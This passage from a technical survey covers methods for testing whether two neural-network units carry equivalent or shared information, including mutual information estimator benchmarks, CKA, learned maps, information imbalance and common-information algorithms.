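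One benchmark tested estimators of mutual information on 40 tasks with up to 25 dimensions per variable and 10,000 samples. Most tasks had no more than 2 nats of mutual information. Most estimates were reliable when X and Y were single variables or the data were Gaussian. Histogram estimates were unusable once X and Y had four or more dimensions in total.

KSG did well when every dimension carried some of the shared information, but badly when only two pairs of dimensions did. In the second case, its estimate fell from about 70% of the true value with five dimensions per variable to only 10% with 25. The irrelevant dimensions dominate the distances, so the nearest neighbours are no longer close in the dimensions that carry the shared information. The neural estimators' accuracy changed little on these tasks, although they too gave underestimates when ten pairs of dimensions each carried a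 little of the information.

The most worrying result for tests of equivalence is that recoding the data can make the estimates less accurate. On Gaussian data with three dimensions per variable, the neural estimators were accurate up to about 5 nats. Czyż and colleagues then applied a spiral map, which rotates each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. The map is invertible, but the estimates became inaccurate at 2 nats. A researcher could therefore find less shared information between two units only because one unit's code is more twisted.

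Foresti and colleagues found the same with newer methods and more dimensions. They tested MINDE, an estimator based on diffusion models. It adds noise to X, trains a network to remove the noise, once with access to Y and once without, and computes the mutual information from the difference. With 100,000 samples and 64 dimensions per variable, its better version, MINDE-C, recovered about 100 of 128 nats on Gaussian data. It recovered only 50 after they applied the same increasing function to every coordinate to make its values uniform.

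MINDE's estimates have no ceiling of ln N, but they can miss much of the information that near-copies share. For numerical reasons, MINDE always trains on data with at least a little noise added. When one unit almost determines the other, a large part of their shared information lies in differences so small that this noise removes them. MINDE also needs more data than the other methods and tends to overestimate shared information when it has too little data.

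Shared information is also hard to estimate for units that are rarely active, as Foresti and colleagues illustrate with an artificial channel. Suppose two units are both off on 99% of inputs, and on the other 1% both take the same value, which is one of 1,000 equally common values. They share about 0.125 nats, and 92% of this comes from the 1% of inputs on which they are active. A sample of 10,000 inputs contains only about 100 of these, too few to cover the 1,000 values. In experiments with a channel of this kind, the estimators tended to miss the rare part, and their estimates were too low. Dictionary features, which are inactive on most inputs, have much the same structure.

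Gaussian data can be harder for estimators than real data. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024) increased the number of independent sources of shared information to 16. Every estimator became inaccurate on Gaussian data, but some remained accurate on images and on sentence embeddings.

### Compressing the data first

Whole layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the dependence between two layers may involve far fewer. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that this smaller number determines how much data an estimator needs. They generated two sets of ten latent variables that shared 4 bits of information, then passed each set through its own random network to expand it to 500 dimensions. InfoNCE, combined with their procedure for stopping and correcting the estimate, recovered the 4 bits from only 256 samples.

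The estimate stopped working when they spread the same 4 bits over more latent variables. With 100 variables on each side, it recovered only part of the information, even with about 100,000 samples. With 500, it was still far too low. Each pair of variables shared only 0.04 bits in the first case and 0.008 in the second, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

The critic's design also affects how many samples an accurate estimate requires. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) compares two critics on data whose dependence has several clusters. A separable critic needed about seven effective dimensions to represent that dependence, while a hybrid critic needed about one and reached an accurate estimate with far fewer samples.

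Foresti and colleagues instead compressed the data before estimating. They paired images of the same class, so that the class was the only shared information, and compared raw images of digits with photographs that a trained network had reduced to 16 or 512 numbers. The true value was 2.3 nats in each case, and the errors, also in nats, were:

| Data | MINE | InfoNCE | KSG | MINDE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
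| Raw digits, 784 pixels | 0.40 | too slow | too slow | 0.51 |
| Photographs, 16 numbers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Photographs, 512 numbers | 0.02 | 0.03 | too slow | unstable |

The first row uses different images from the other two, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of compression. But they also report that the neural estimators failed completely on the raw photographs. They conclude that no estimator is best in every case, and that compressing the data first helps even neural methods.

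Compression can only remove information, so an accurate estimate of the information two compressed units share is a lower bound for the original units, though it can be far below the true value. Abdelaleem and colleagues object to methods that compress X and Y separately, because each compression may keep what varies most in its own unit and drop a weaker signal that both units share.

Compression can also make units look equivalent when they are not. Take again the units (b1,b2) and (b1,b3), which are 2 bits apart. If we compress both to b1, the distance drops to 0. A match between compressed units shows that they share a summary, but to show that the full units are equivalent, the researcher also has to compare the shared information with the full units' entropy.

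*NMINE* (2026) estimates normalized mutual information entirely with neural networks, and it was more accurate than a KSG-based version on Gaussian data with one to eight dimensions. But it estimates the entropy of each continuous variable by comparing the variable with a uniform reference. This gives differential entropy, so the normalized score can depend on a unit's scale.

### A checking routine

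Since no estimator is reliable in every case, a researcher has to test the chosen one on the units being studied. The test needs a case where the shared information is known to be zero, a known upper limit, and some evidence that the result doesn't depend on the sample size or the method.

**Shuffled pairs give the zero level.** One can shuffle the pairs, as in the example of the attention heads, and rerun the whole procedure, including any training. Any shared information in the new estimate is bias. In the example with five binned neurons per unit, this would reveal the spurious 6.6 bits. It would also have revealed the bias of a second version of MINDE tested by Foresti and colleagues, which reported about 4 nats for independent photographs reduced to 16 numbers. Repeating the shuffle shows how much the zero level varies.

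**A known recoding gives the ceiling.** The ceiling is the estimate of the information that X shares with an invertible function of itself. For a layer, the function could be a random rotation followed by an increasing function on each neuron. If the unit is noisy, one can apply the function to a second reading on the same inputs, so that the true value is I(U;U′). Equivalent units of this kind are unlikely to score much higher. With the five binned neurons, the ceiling is 9.9 bits, so only scores between 6.6 and 9.9 are informative. Estimators respond differently to different recodings, so it is best to try several, including a strongly curved one. Testing a damaged copy, such as X with one neuron removed, shows whether the estimator can detect a small loss.

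Repeating the estimate with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 inputs separates real information from artifacts. For the five binned neurons, the spurious information falls from 6.6 to 5.7 bits when the sample doubles from 10,000 to 20,000. An estimate capped at log₂ N rises by one bit with each doubling. With InfoNCE, the batch size has to grow as well.

Abdelaleem and colleagues correct for the effect of limited data. They split the data into two, three and up to ten equal parts, estimate the mutual information in each part, and plot the average against the number of parts. If the points lie on a straight line, they extend it to zero parts, which corresponds to unlimited data. If the points curve, they report that the estimate has failed. They also stop training the estimator when its score on held-out data peaks, and report its score on the training data at that point. On pairs of distorted digits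 that share only their class, this method gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 samples, compared with a true value of 3.3 bits.

**Two estimators of different kinds should agree.** KSG on compressed units and InfoNCE on the originals are a useful pair because KSG relies on distances and InfoNCE on a trained critic. Abdelaleem and colleagues treat a large gap between InfoNCE and SMILE as a sign that the true value is high or the estimates are noisy. Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if both estimates are well below the maximum each method can return. With 1,024 inputs, all in one batch, InfoNCE can't exceed 10 bits and KSG with k = 1 can't exceed about 9.4, so if two layers share 15 bits, the estimates could agree closely and both be too low.

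Units that pass all four checks will usually carry only a few bits at the chosen resolution. For units that carry more, a researcher can train a map to predict one unit's values from the other's and test it on new inputs.

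## Choosing the recodings allowed and testing them with learned maps

A researcher can test whether units A and B are equivalent, without estimating entropies, by training one map to predict B's values from A's and another to predict A's from B's. If both maps predict accurately on new inputs, each unit is at least approximately a function of the other. The result depends on which functions the maps may use. Shannon's definition allows any function, including lookup tables that no later layer could apply, while a correlation between two neurons allows only straight lines.

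*Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) describes a scheme that covers many published similarity measures. The researcher chooses a class of permitted maps for each unit, finds the maps that bring the two sets of activations closest together, and reports the remaining distance. Differences that a permitted map can remove don't affect this distance, so the choice of map class determines which recodings count as harmless.

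### Map classes from narrow to wide

| Map class | Differences it ignores | Where a network can undo them |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and positive scaling | Order and scale of the neurons | Between layers of rectified neurons |
| Rotation | Choice of axes | Wherever the next step is linear |
| Invertible linear map | Choice of axes and the stretch along each direction | Wherever the next step is linear |
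| Smooth invertible network | Bends and twists as well | In later layers with enough neurons |
| Any bijection | Everything except which inputs have different values | Possibly nowhere |

The narrowest class of recodings comes from an exact symmetry of rectified neurons. If c is positive, rectifying cx gives c times the rectified value of x. We can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the network's output. Reordering the neurons along with their weights doesn't change the output either.

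Rotations preserve the distances between inputs. Here they include reflections and permutations, but not the separate scaling of each neuron. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a measure unaffected by rotations and by separate scaling must be unaffected by every invertible linear map, because every such map is a rotation followed by a stretch along each axis and another rotation.

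A smooth invertible network can bend the space of activations as well as stretch it. One design, the reversible residual network, splits the activations into halves u and v. It adds a function of v to u, then a function of the new u to v. Subtracting the same amounts in reverse order recovers the original values, however complicated the two functions are.

Inverting a permutation or applying two in a row gives another permutation, and the same holds for rotations, invertible linear maps and bijections. Equivalence within each of these classes is therefore transitive. Harvey and colleagues note that the distance left after the best rotation also satisfies the triangle inequality. Equivalence need not be transitive when the maps are networks of a fixed small size. If one hidden layer is enough to translate A into B and B into C, translating A into C may take two, so each pair needs its own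 test.

### An exact symmetry of attention heads

In an attention head, the value matrix W_V turns the vector at each position into a shorter value vector. The head takes a weighted average of these value vectors, and the output matrix W_O turns the average into the head's output. Let xⱼ be the vector at position j, written as a row, and let aᵢⱼ be the weight that position i gives to position j. The output at position i is

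oᵢ = (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V) W_O.

Now take any invertible matrix M of the right size and replace W_V by W_V M and W_O by M⁻¹W_O.

1. Each value vector xⱼW_V becomes xⱼW_V M.
2. The weights aᵢⱼ depend on two other matrices, for queries and keys, so they stay the same. The weighted average is therefore the old average multiplied by M.
3. The new output matrix multiplies this by M⁻¹W_O. Since MM⁻¹ is the identity, the output is the same as before.

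In GPT-2 small, value vectors have 64 entries, so M is a 64 × 64 matrix, and we can choose its 4,096 entries almost freely. Two copies of a head could differ in every entry of their value vectors and still give the same output on every input. A comparison of value vectors should therefore allow all invertible linear maps. Researchers can instead compare the heads' outputs, which M doesn't affect.

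Kornblith and colleagues describe a similar relation for ordinary layers. If we multiply a layer's activations by a matrix A and the next layer's weights by A⁻¹, the next layer computes the same result. However, a rectified layer can't always produce the transformed activations, because some may be negative. In that case, the relation shows that a next layer with suitable weights could use either code, but not that the network could have learned either one.

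### Linear maps and wide layers

Allowing every invertible linear map makes a comparison meaningless when each layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove this for any similarity score that such maps leave unchanged, provided that each layer's activation vectors, one for each input, are linearly independent.

1. Add p − n rows to X to make an invertible square matrix X′. Do the same for Y to get Y′.
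2. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This is an invertible linear map, and X′A = Y′.
3. The first n rows of this equation give XA = Y.

The map A turns X into Y exactly, whatever the two layers compute. A score that invertible linear maps don't change therefore gives X and Y the same similarity to any third layer. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 neurons, for example, the score would be the same for a trained layer and a table of random numbers. The linear map here works as a lookup table, like the function that made any two units with distinct values look equivalent.

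With fewer neurons than inputs, the problem is milder but remains. A map fitted from 500 random predictors to an unrelated neuron on 1,000 inputs explains about half of the neuron's variance. This share is called R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions only as accurate as always predicting the neuron's mean. On new inputs, the same map has an R² of about −1, so its squared error is twice that of always predicting the mean. Testing on new inputs therefore exposes the false match, provided the researcher finalizes the map beforehand.

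Kornblith and colleagues also object to linear invariance because the scale of a direction can matter. Gradient descent learns faster along directions of high variance, and networks trained from different random seeds develop similar high-variance directions. They therefore recommend ignoring only rotations and a single overall scaling factor. Their measure, centered kernel alignment or CKA, compares the similarities between pairs of inputs in one layer with those in the other. Its linear version is

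CKA(X,Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where each neuron has mean zero and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

They tested it on ten image classifiers with the same architecture but different random seeds. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer of another and checked whether it was in the same position. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA and 45.4% with linear regression. The figures were only 1.4% and 10.6% for two scores based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which is unaffected by any invertible linear map. The gap largely disappeared in translation transformers, where the better CCA score was right in 88% to 95% of cases and linear CKA in 74% to 96%, depending on where in each layer they recorded the activations.

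An accurate test of equivalence can fail to identify a layer's position, because two neighbouring layers can carry the same information and would then both match the same layer in another network. CKA can miss a loss of information. Suppose X consists of two independent neurons with equal variance. CKA is 0.71 if Y contains the same two neurons but the second is 100 times weaker, and it is still 0.71 if Y leaves out the second neuron altogether, although an invertible linear map can recover X exactly only in the first case.

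### Any network can match any algorithm

If all bijections are allowed, any two layers that each give every input a different activation vector count as equivalent, so the test can't tell most layers apart. Kornblith and colleagues reject mutual information as a measure of similarity for a related reason. In a network whose layers are all invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input, so it is the same for every pair.

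Intervening on the network as well as observing it might avoid this. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a theory of when a simple algorithm describes what a network computes. In this theory, changing a variable in the algorithm should have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. To find that part, researchers train an invertible alignment map that translates a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. They then run the network on one input, replace those coordinates with their values from another input, translate back and finish the run. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

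Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a perfect alignment map between a network and an algorithm always exists if the map can be any bijection on each layer. They make five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
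- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest how such a map can succeed. Every input has its own activation vector, so the map can assign each vector the values that the algorithm would compute for that input. After a swap, it can output an activation vector that leads to the required answer. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data.

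Their experiments show that training can find such maps anyway. One task was to label two pairs of vectors as true if both pairs contained equal vectors or neither did, and false otherwise. A small network solved this almost perfectly. Rotations were much less accurate in its third layer than in the earlier ones, but maps made of reversible networks were close to perfect in all three, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the map class. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights. For another candidate algorithm, which copies the first vector, all the maps stayed near 50%, so even the more flexible maps had limits in practice.

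In the other main task, a model had to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest never learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned every model with an algorithm that solves it. The alignment was perfect even for models with random weights. When the map was an eight-layer reversible network, it aligned the largest model almost perfectly from the start of training, although the model began to do the task only after about 3,000 steps.

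The map had low accuracy on test sentences whose names did not appear in the training sentences. This suggests that it had learned facts about particular names instead of how the model represents names. Testing on new sentences with familiar names had not revealed the problem, so researchers should hold out whole categories of content, such as all sentences with certain names, as well as individual inputs.

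Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that the network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they learn nothing about the network from a match. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

### Codes that a later layer can undo

Restricting the test to linear maps can make equivalent units look different, even when the network could easily translate between them. For example, the earlier pair of fair bits A = (b1,b2) can be relabelled as B = (b1,e), where e is 1 when b1 and b2 are equal. The best linear map from A to B recovers b1 perfectly but explains none of the variance of e, so its overall R² is 0.5.

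Two rectified neurons are enough to compute e from A. If r is the rectifier, then

e = 1 − r(b1 + b2) + 2r(b1 + b2 − 1).

The formula gives 1 for (0,0) and (1,1) and 0 for the other two cases. It also recovers b2 from b1 and e, since b2 is 1 exactly when b1 and e are equal. A transformer layer usually has thousands of such neurons, so a later layer could use either code.

Sutter and colleagues see no reason in principle why networks, which compute non-linear functions, should encode everything linearly. They cite several studies that found non-linear codes in trained networks. But in the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose with the model's own performance, while complex maps were almost perfect throughout. They take this as intuitive support for linear codes but say they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself,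 so even these maps may have learned part of the task.

When the goal is to learn whether a later layer could use either unit, a reasonable compromise is to allow maps with one hidden layer no wider than the network's own. This would include the code for e but exclude large lookup tables. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have to choose which maps to allow case by case.

### Charging for complexity

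A researcher can accept any map but count its complexity as part of the distance, instead of excluding complex maps. *Information Distance* (Bennett, Gács and colleagues, 1998) defines the distance between two strings as the length of the shortest program that converts each into the other. Unlike the information distance D, this distance compares individual strings instead of random variables, and it counts instructions useful in both directions only once. For example, for two independent random strings of equal length, the program only has to store which digits differ, because flipping those digits turns either string into the other.

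We can apply this to the activations of two units on 10,000 inputs, written as two lists of numbers. If one list holds the cubes of the other, a short program can convert one into the other. If the lists hold unrelated random numbers, the program has to specify at least the order of the second list's values, which takes about 118,000 bits. The entropy calculation gave a distance of 0 in both cases because it didn't count the bits needed to specify the lookup table.

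No general method can compute the length of the shortest program, so this distance is an ideal rather than a practical test. It also ignores running time, as Bennett and colleagues stress. A short program that tries every possible answer counts as a simple translation even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to finish.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, set a limit on the predictor instead. They choose a family V of models, each of which turns a value of X into a probability distribution over the values of Y. The family must also allow a model to ignore X. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average value of −log₂ p(y) that any model in V achieves when it sees X, where p(y) is the probability it gave to the value that occurred. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest value without X. The usable information from X to Y is

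I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible model, this is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear maps that predict the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance, it is proportional to R² times the total variance of Y. So the R² of a linear regression measures the information that a linear predictor can use. In the example with two bits, a linear classifier gets 0 bits about e from (b1,b2), while a classifier with two rectified neurons gets the full bit.

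Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to show how usable information differs from Shannon's mutual information. An encrypted text and its decrypted version have the same mutual information with the topic of the message, but a language model can predict the topic only from the decrypted version, so decryption creates usable information. Y can also be easy to predict from X even when X is hard to predict from Y, so a test of equivalence has to measure usable information in both directions.

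Researchers can also estimate usable information reliably when V is simple enough. Xu and colleagues prove that if the models' log-probabilities are bounded, the estimation error is at most a term for the complexity of V plus a term that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of inputs. For many common families, the complexity term shrinks at the same rate. The ceilings on certifying large amounts of mutual information don't apply, because the estimate covers only the information V can use. But the theory gives no way to choose V, so the dilemma remains.

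Researchers faced the same problem earlier with probes, which are small models that predict a property such as part of speech from a network's activations. Sutter and colleagues list several proposed solutions, including testing how well the probe can memorize arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe the probe and its errors. They conclude that none of these solved the problem.

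### Fitting maps in both directions

In practice, a researcher can fit several map classes and report the simplest one that succeeds.

1. Divide the inputs into training and test sets. Keep passages from the same document together, and reserve some names or topics for the test set.
2. For each map class, fit one map from A to B and another from B to A on the training set. Use part of the training set to decide when to stop training and which settings to use.
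3. Compute each map's R² on the test set, as one minus the squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the mean. Report it for individual neurons or directions too, because a few with high variance can dominate the total.
4. Shuffle the pairs, as when checking an estimator, and repeat the whole procedure. The training score shows how much the maps can memorize. The test score should be close to zero or negative, and a clearly positive one points to a mistake in the procedure.
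5. Replace the network that contains A with an untrained one of the same architecture, and fit maps between the corresponding unit and B.

The untrained network is an important control because random layers keep much of the information in their inputs. A powerful map may be able to compute B from that information even if A is unrelated to B. The most flexible maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments would have failed this control because they also aligned random networks. Kornblith and colleagues' measure, CKA, passed because it was much lower between trained and untrained networks than between trained networks.

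The scores then have the following readings:

| A to B | B to A | Untrained unit and B | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | A and B are nearly equivalent for this map class |
| High | Low | Low | B is a function of A, but A may have extra information |
| High | High | High | The map may be computing the match itself |
| Low | Low | Low | The map class is too narrow, or the units differ |

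These readings are provisional because neither a low nor a high R² reliably shows how much information is missing.

### When one missing bit gives an R² of zero

Let A be uniform on [−1,1] and let B = A². Then B is a function of A, but not the reverse, because B loses the sign. The scores are:

| Direction | R² of the best linear map | R² of the best flexible map | Information missing |
|---|---|---|---|
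| A to B | 0 | 1 | None |
| B to A | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

A linear map from A to B fails because each value of A and its negative give the same B, so the covariance is 0. A flexible map can learn to square A and predict B perfectly.

Even a perfectly flexible map from B to A gets an R² of 0. If B is 0.25, A is either 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is their average, 0. The same is true for every value of B, so the best map always predicts 0, which is also the best prediction without access to B. But B determines A exactly except for its sign.

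A model that predicts a probability distribution doesn't have this problem. Suppose we divide the range of A into 1,024 equal bins, which gives A 10 bits of entropy. For each value of B, the model can give probability one half to each of the two bins A could be in. This leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the usable information from B to A is 9 bits out of 10. Predicting |A| from B is another check, and gives an R² of 1.

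One missing bit can also have almost no effect on R². Suppose A is a standard Gaussian and B is A plus or minus 0.05, where the sign depends on an unrelated fair bit in the input. The best linear maps have an R² of 0.9975 in both directions, although each unit leaves about 1 bit of the other unknown. R² measures the share of variance a map explains, and a single bit can account for all of a unit's variance or only a tiny part of it. A researcher claiming equivalence in Shannon's sense should therefore report a score in bits at a stated resolution as well as R².

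### Information imbalance

Training maps for many pairs of layers takes time, and the result depends on how well the training went. Information imbalance, which Glielmo and colleagues introduced in 2022, requires no training. It tests whether inputs close together in one unit are also close together in the other. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues, 2025) computes it from A to B as follows.

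1. For each of N inputs, find its nearest neighbour according to the activations in A.
2. Rank all the other inputs by their distance from this input in B, and look up the rank of the neighbour found in step 1.
3. Average these ranks over all inputs and multiply by 2/N.

The result, Δ(A→B), is close to 0 if nearest neighbours in A are also very close in B. If the units are unrelated, the neighbour's rank in B averages about N/2, so Δ is about 1. When Δ is near 0 in both directions, the units are locally equivalent. When Δ(A→B) is much lower than Δ(B→A), A carries information that B lacks.

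If A is uniform on [−1,1] and B = A², Δ(A→B) is about 0 with many inputs. For Δ(B→A), consider an input with value a in A. Half the time, its nearest neighbour in B has the same sign in A and is also very close to a. Otherwise, the neighbour is near −a, and on average two thirds of all inputs are closer to a than −a is. The average rank is therefore about N/3, which makes Δ(B→A) about 0.67. This is clearly below the value for independent units, so the measure detects that B still has information about A, which R² does not.

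The measure needs only the distances between inputs, so *DADApy* (2022), a software package that computes it, can also compare objects that have no list of features, such as protein sequences. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) uses the measure because, in high dimensions, each input's close neighbours can remain informative even when long-range distances are unreliable.

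Information imbalance depends on direction, so it is useful when one unit contains the information in another. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) tested this on artificial data in which one representation predicted another better than the reverse. Information imbalance identified the more predictive representation, while CKA showed only how closely the two were aligned, because it gives the same score in both directions. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) found a similar one-way relation between the representations of the language models Pythia and OPT and those of Llama.

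Umar and colleagues also examined its connection to information theory. Let K be the divergence, in nats, between the distribution of distances in B for pairs that nearly coincide in A and the distribution for all pairs. An earlier result gives approximately

Δ(A→B) ≥ 2e^(−K−1).

A Δ of 0.01 therefore requires K to be at least 4.3 nats. For Gaussian variables, the calculated bound was close to the true value when the two variables were strongly related. It was looser when they were independent, at 0.74 compared with a true value of 1. The bound concerns information about distances, not the mutual information between the units' values.

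Rotations and changes of overall scale don't affect the measure, but other linear maps can. Suppose two units contain the same two independent neurons, but one neuron is 100 times weaker in the second unit. With 1,000 inputs, an input's nearest neighbour in the second unit can have a very different value of the weak neuron. The imbalance then makes the second unit look less informative, even though scaling the weak neuron back up recovers all the information.

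### What label noise changed

Umar and colleagues used information imbalance to test whether wrong training labels change a network's internal representations. They trained networks of different widths to recognize handwritten digits or objects in photographs, and replaced some of the training labels with random ones. They compared the networks on 2,000 test images.

With noisy labels, test error fell as the networks became wider, then rose, then fell again. The imbalance between the hidden layers of networks trained from different random seeds followed a similar curve. In the widest networks, the imbalance fell towards 0 at every level of label noise, so their hidden layers were locally equivalent even when their predictions were poor.

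The layers just before the final probabilities became nearly equivalent across wide networks only when the labels had no noise. More label noise made these layers more different from one network to another. The noise seemed to affect mainly the last step of the computation, while the hidden layers stayed much the same.

In a comparison of networks trained on clean and noisy labels, which hidden layers were more informative depended on the network's width. In narrow networks, layers trained on noisy labels were slightly more informative. In wider networks with more parameters than training examples, layers trained on clean labels were more informative, and in the widest networks the difference disappeared. A symmetric measure could have shown how similar the layers were, but not which were more informative.

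The most important result for tests of equivalence concerns random, untrained hidden layers and layers trained on clean labels. As Umar and colleagues increased the number of parameters and training examples together, each kind of layer became almost perfectly predictable from the other. Layers trained on entirely random labels were less informative than untrained layers in the larger networks, and classifiers built on them were less accurate. The experiments used small networks and two simple image data sets, so the results may differ for larger models.

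For these wide networks, an imbalance near 0 between two trained layers is weak evidence that training produced the same features in both. An untrained layer would match either of them almost as well, because all three layers mostly preserve which images are close together.

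## Measuring what two units share when they are not equivalent

Most pairs of units are not equivalent, but they may still share information. In the three-bit table, (b1,b2) and (b1,b3) share b1 exactly, and their mutual information is 1 bit. b1 and its copy with 10% of values flipped are only statistically related, and their mutual information is 0.53 bits. We can't tell from either number whether there is a variable that both units determine.

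### Common information and its algorithm

The common information of X and Y is the largest variable that we can compute exactly from either of them alone. Peter Gács and János Körner defined its amount in 1973 as the highest entropy of any variable Z for which

Z = f(X) = g(Y).

Shannon's lattice paper did not explain how to find this variable. *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* gives an algorithm:

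1. List the values of X and the values of Y. Link a value x to a value y if they occur together on at least one input.
2. Start at any value and follow the links until they lead to nothing new. The values reached form a connected component. Repeat from a value outside it until every value belongs to a component.
3. Give each component a label. The label is the common variable Z, and its entropy is the amount of common information.

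Each value of X or Y lies in one component, so each unit determines the label. No variable that both units determine can make finer distinctions than the label does. If Z = f(X) = g(Y) and x is linked to y, then f(x) = g(y), so Z is the same at both ends of a link and therefore constant within a component. The running time grows at most with the square of the total number of values.

For (b1,b2) and (b1,b3), the values 00 and 01 of one unit occur only with 00 and 01 of the other, and 10 and 11 occur only with 10 and 11. This gives two components, each covering half of the inputs. The value of b1 identifies the component, so the units have exactly 1 bit of common information.

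For the flipped copy, each value of one unit occurs with both values of the other, so all the values fall into a single component. The label is therefore constant, and the common information is 0.

The two measures are related by

I(X;Y) = H(Z) + I(X;Y|Z),

where the last term is the mutual information that remains on average once Z is known. It is zero for the first pair and the full 0.53 bits for the second.

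### One input can remove a whole bit

Suppose two neurons each fire on the same 5,000 of 10,000 inputs. They have 1 bit of mutual information and 1 bit of common information. If the second neuron stops firing on one of those inputs, their mutual information falls to 0.999 bits, but their common information falls to 0 because that input links the two components.

Binning activations makes it especially easy to miss common information. With four equal-width bins, the bins of X and X cubed overlap in a chain, so the algorithm finds one component and returns zero common information, even though the two units are equivalent. Quantile bins fix this case, but a little noise will push some inputs across a bin edge and link the bins again. Without bins, if each of N inputs has a distinct activation, each forms its own component, and any two units seem to share log₂ N bits.

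The algorithm works on real activations only if they have gaps, as when a neuron is always near 0 or near 1. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, consider it an advantage that common information counts only information that each unit determines on its own. In their example, two units carry the same bit plus a little noise, which is correlated between them. If the noise never pushes a value past the midpoint, either unit alone determines the bit. Strengthening the correlation can raise the mutual information without limit, but the common information stays at 1 bit as long as neither unit's noise determines any part of the other's.

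### Relaxations that can be learned

Allowing a small error makes the definition less fragile. In 2020, Salamatian, Cohen and Médard proposed finding the function f(X) with the highest entropy for which H(f(X)|Y) is at most some tolerance δ. With δ = 0.01 bits, the neurons that disagree on one input share a full bit again, since only 0.0014 bits are missing. The flipped copy still shares nothing, because 0.47 bits are missing. Kleinman and colleagues consider this problem difficult to solve by training a network and propose another relaxation.

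They let f and g be random functions, so that each unit gives a probability distribution over Z. These distributions must match for every pair of values that occurs together, and Z should carry as much information about the units as possible. The method tolerates mismatches because training penalizes them instead of forbidding them. Randomness alone would not remove the fragility, because values that occur together must have the same distribution. All values in a component therefore share one distribution, and Z can't carry more information about the units than the component's label does.

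Their network is a variational autoencoder with one encoder for each of two inputs. Each encoder produces a common part and a unique part, and decoders reconstruct both inputs. The training loss adds up:

- the reconstruction error;
- a penalty, weighted by λ, on the difference between the two encoders' distributions for the common part;
- a small penalty on information in the common part and a larger one on information in the unique parts.

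Because of the larger penalty, shared information adds less to the loss when it is in the common part. During training, the network takes the common part from one encoder chosen at random, so the decoders can't rely on a combination of the two.

Kleinman and colleagues tested this on pairs of computer-generated images that showed an object of the same shape and size from the same viewpoint, but with independently chosen colours. They then trained classifiers to predict each factor from each part. In bits:

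| Factor | Shared by the pair? | Total | In the common part | In the unique part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | 3 | 2.73 | 0.19 |
| Shape | Yes | 2 | 1.98 | 0.37 |
| Viewpoint | Yes | 3.91 | 3.83 | 0.19 |
| Floor colour | No | 3.32 | −0.01 | 3.31 |
| Wall colour | No | 3.32 | −0.02 | 3.31 |
| Object colour | No | 3.32 | −0.03 | 3.31 |

The slightly negative values come from classifiers that overfitted. The separation also worked when the unique factors of the two images were correlated, which would have raised their mutual information.

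Measuring the amount of common information was harder than separating it from the unique parts. The network's estimate for the common part was 15.0 bits, but the three shared factors contain only 8.9. Kleinman and colleagues warn that this estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true common information. The more accurate figures in the table required knowing the factors in advance. Their proof that an unlimited network would recover the common variable requires a penalty weight of zero on the common part and below 1 on the unique parts. The experiments used 0.1 and 10, so the proof doesn't cover them. The tests used small images and video frames, so the method's accuracy on the activations of two layers is unknown.

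### When the shared variable is unique

Two units can both determine several different variables. If b4 is another fair bit, then (b1,b2,b3) and (b1,b2,b4) both determine b1, b2 and the pair (b1,b2), which are not recodings of each other. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, show which further condition singles out one of them. They call a variable Λ a natural latent over two or more parts of a system if it satisfies two conditions:

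- Redundancy: each part alone determines Λ.
- Mediation: the parts are independent once Λ is known.

In the example, (b1,b2) satisfies both conditions. Knowing only b1 isn't enough for mediation, because the units still share b2.

Natural latents are unique up to recoding. For two parts X and Y, the proof starts with a variable Λ that satisfies mediation and a variable Λ′ that satisfies redundancy.

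1. By redundancy, Λ′ = f(X) = g(Y).
2. Once Λ is known, X and Y are independent, so f(X) and g(Y) are independent too.
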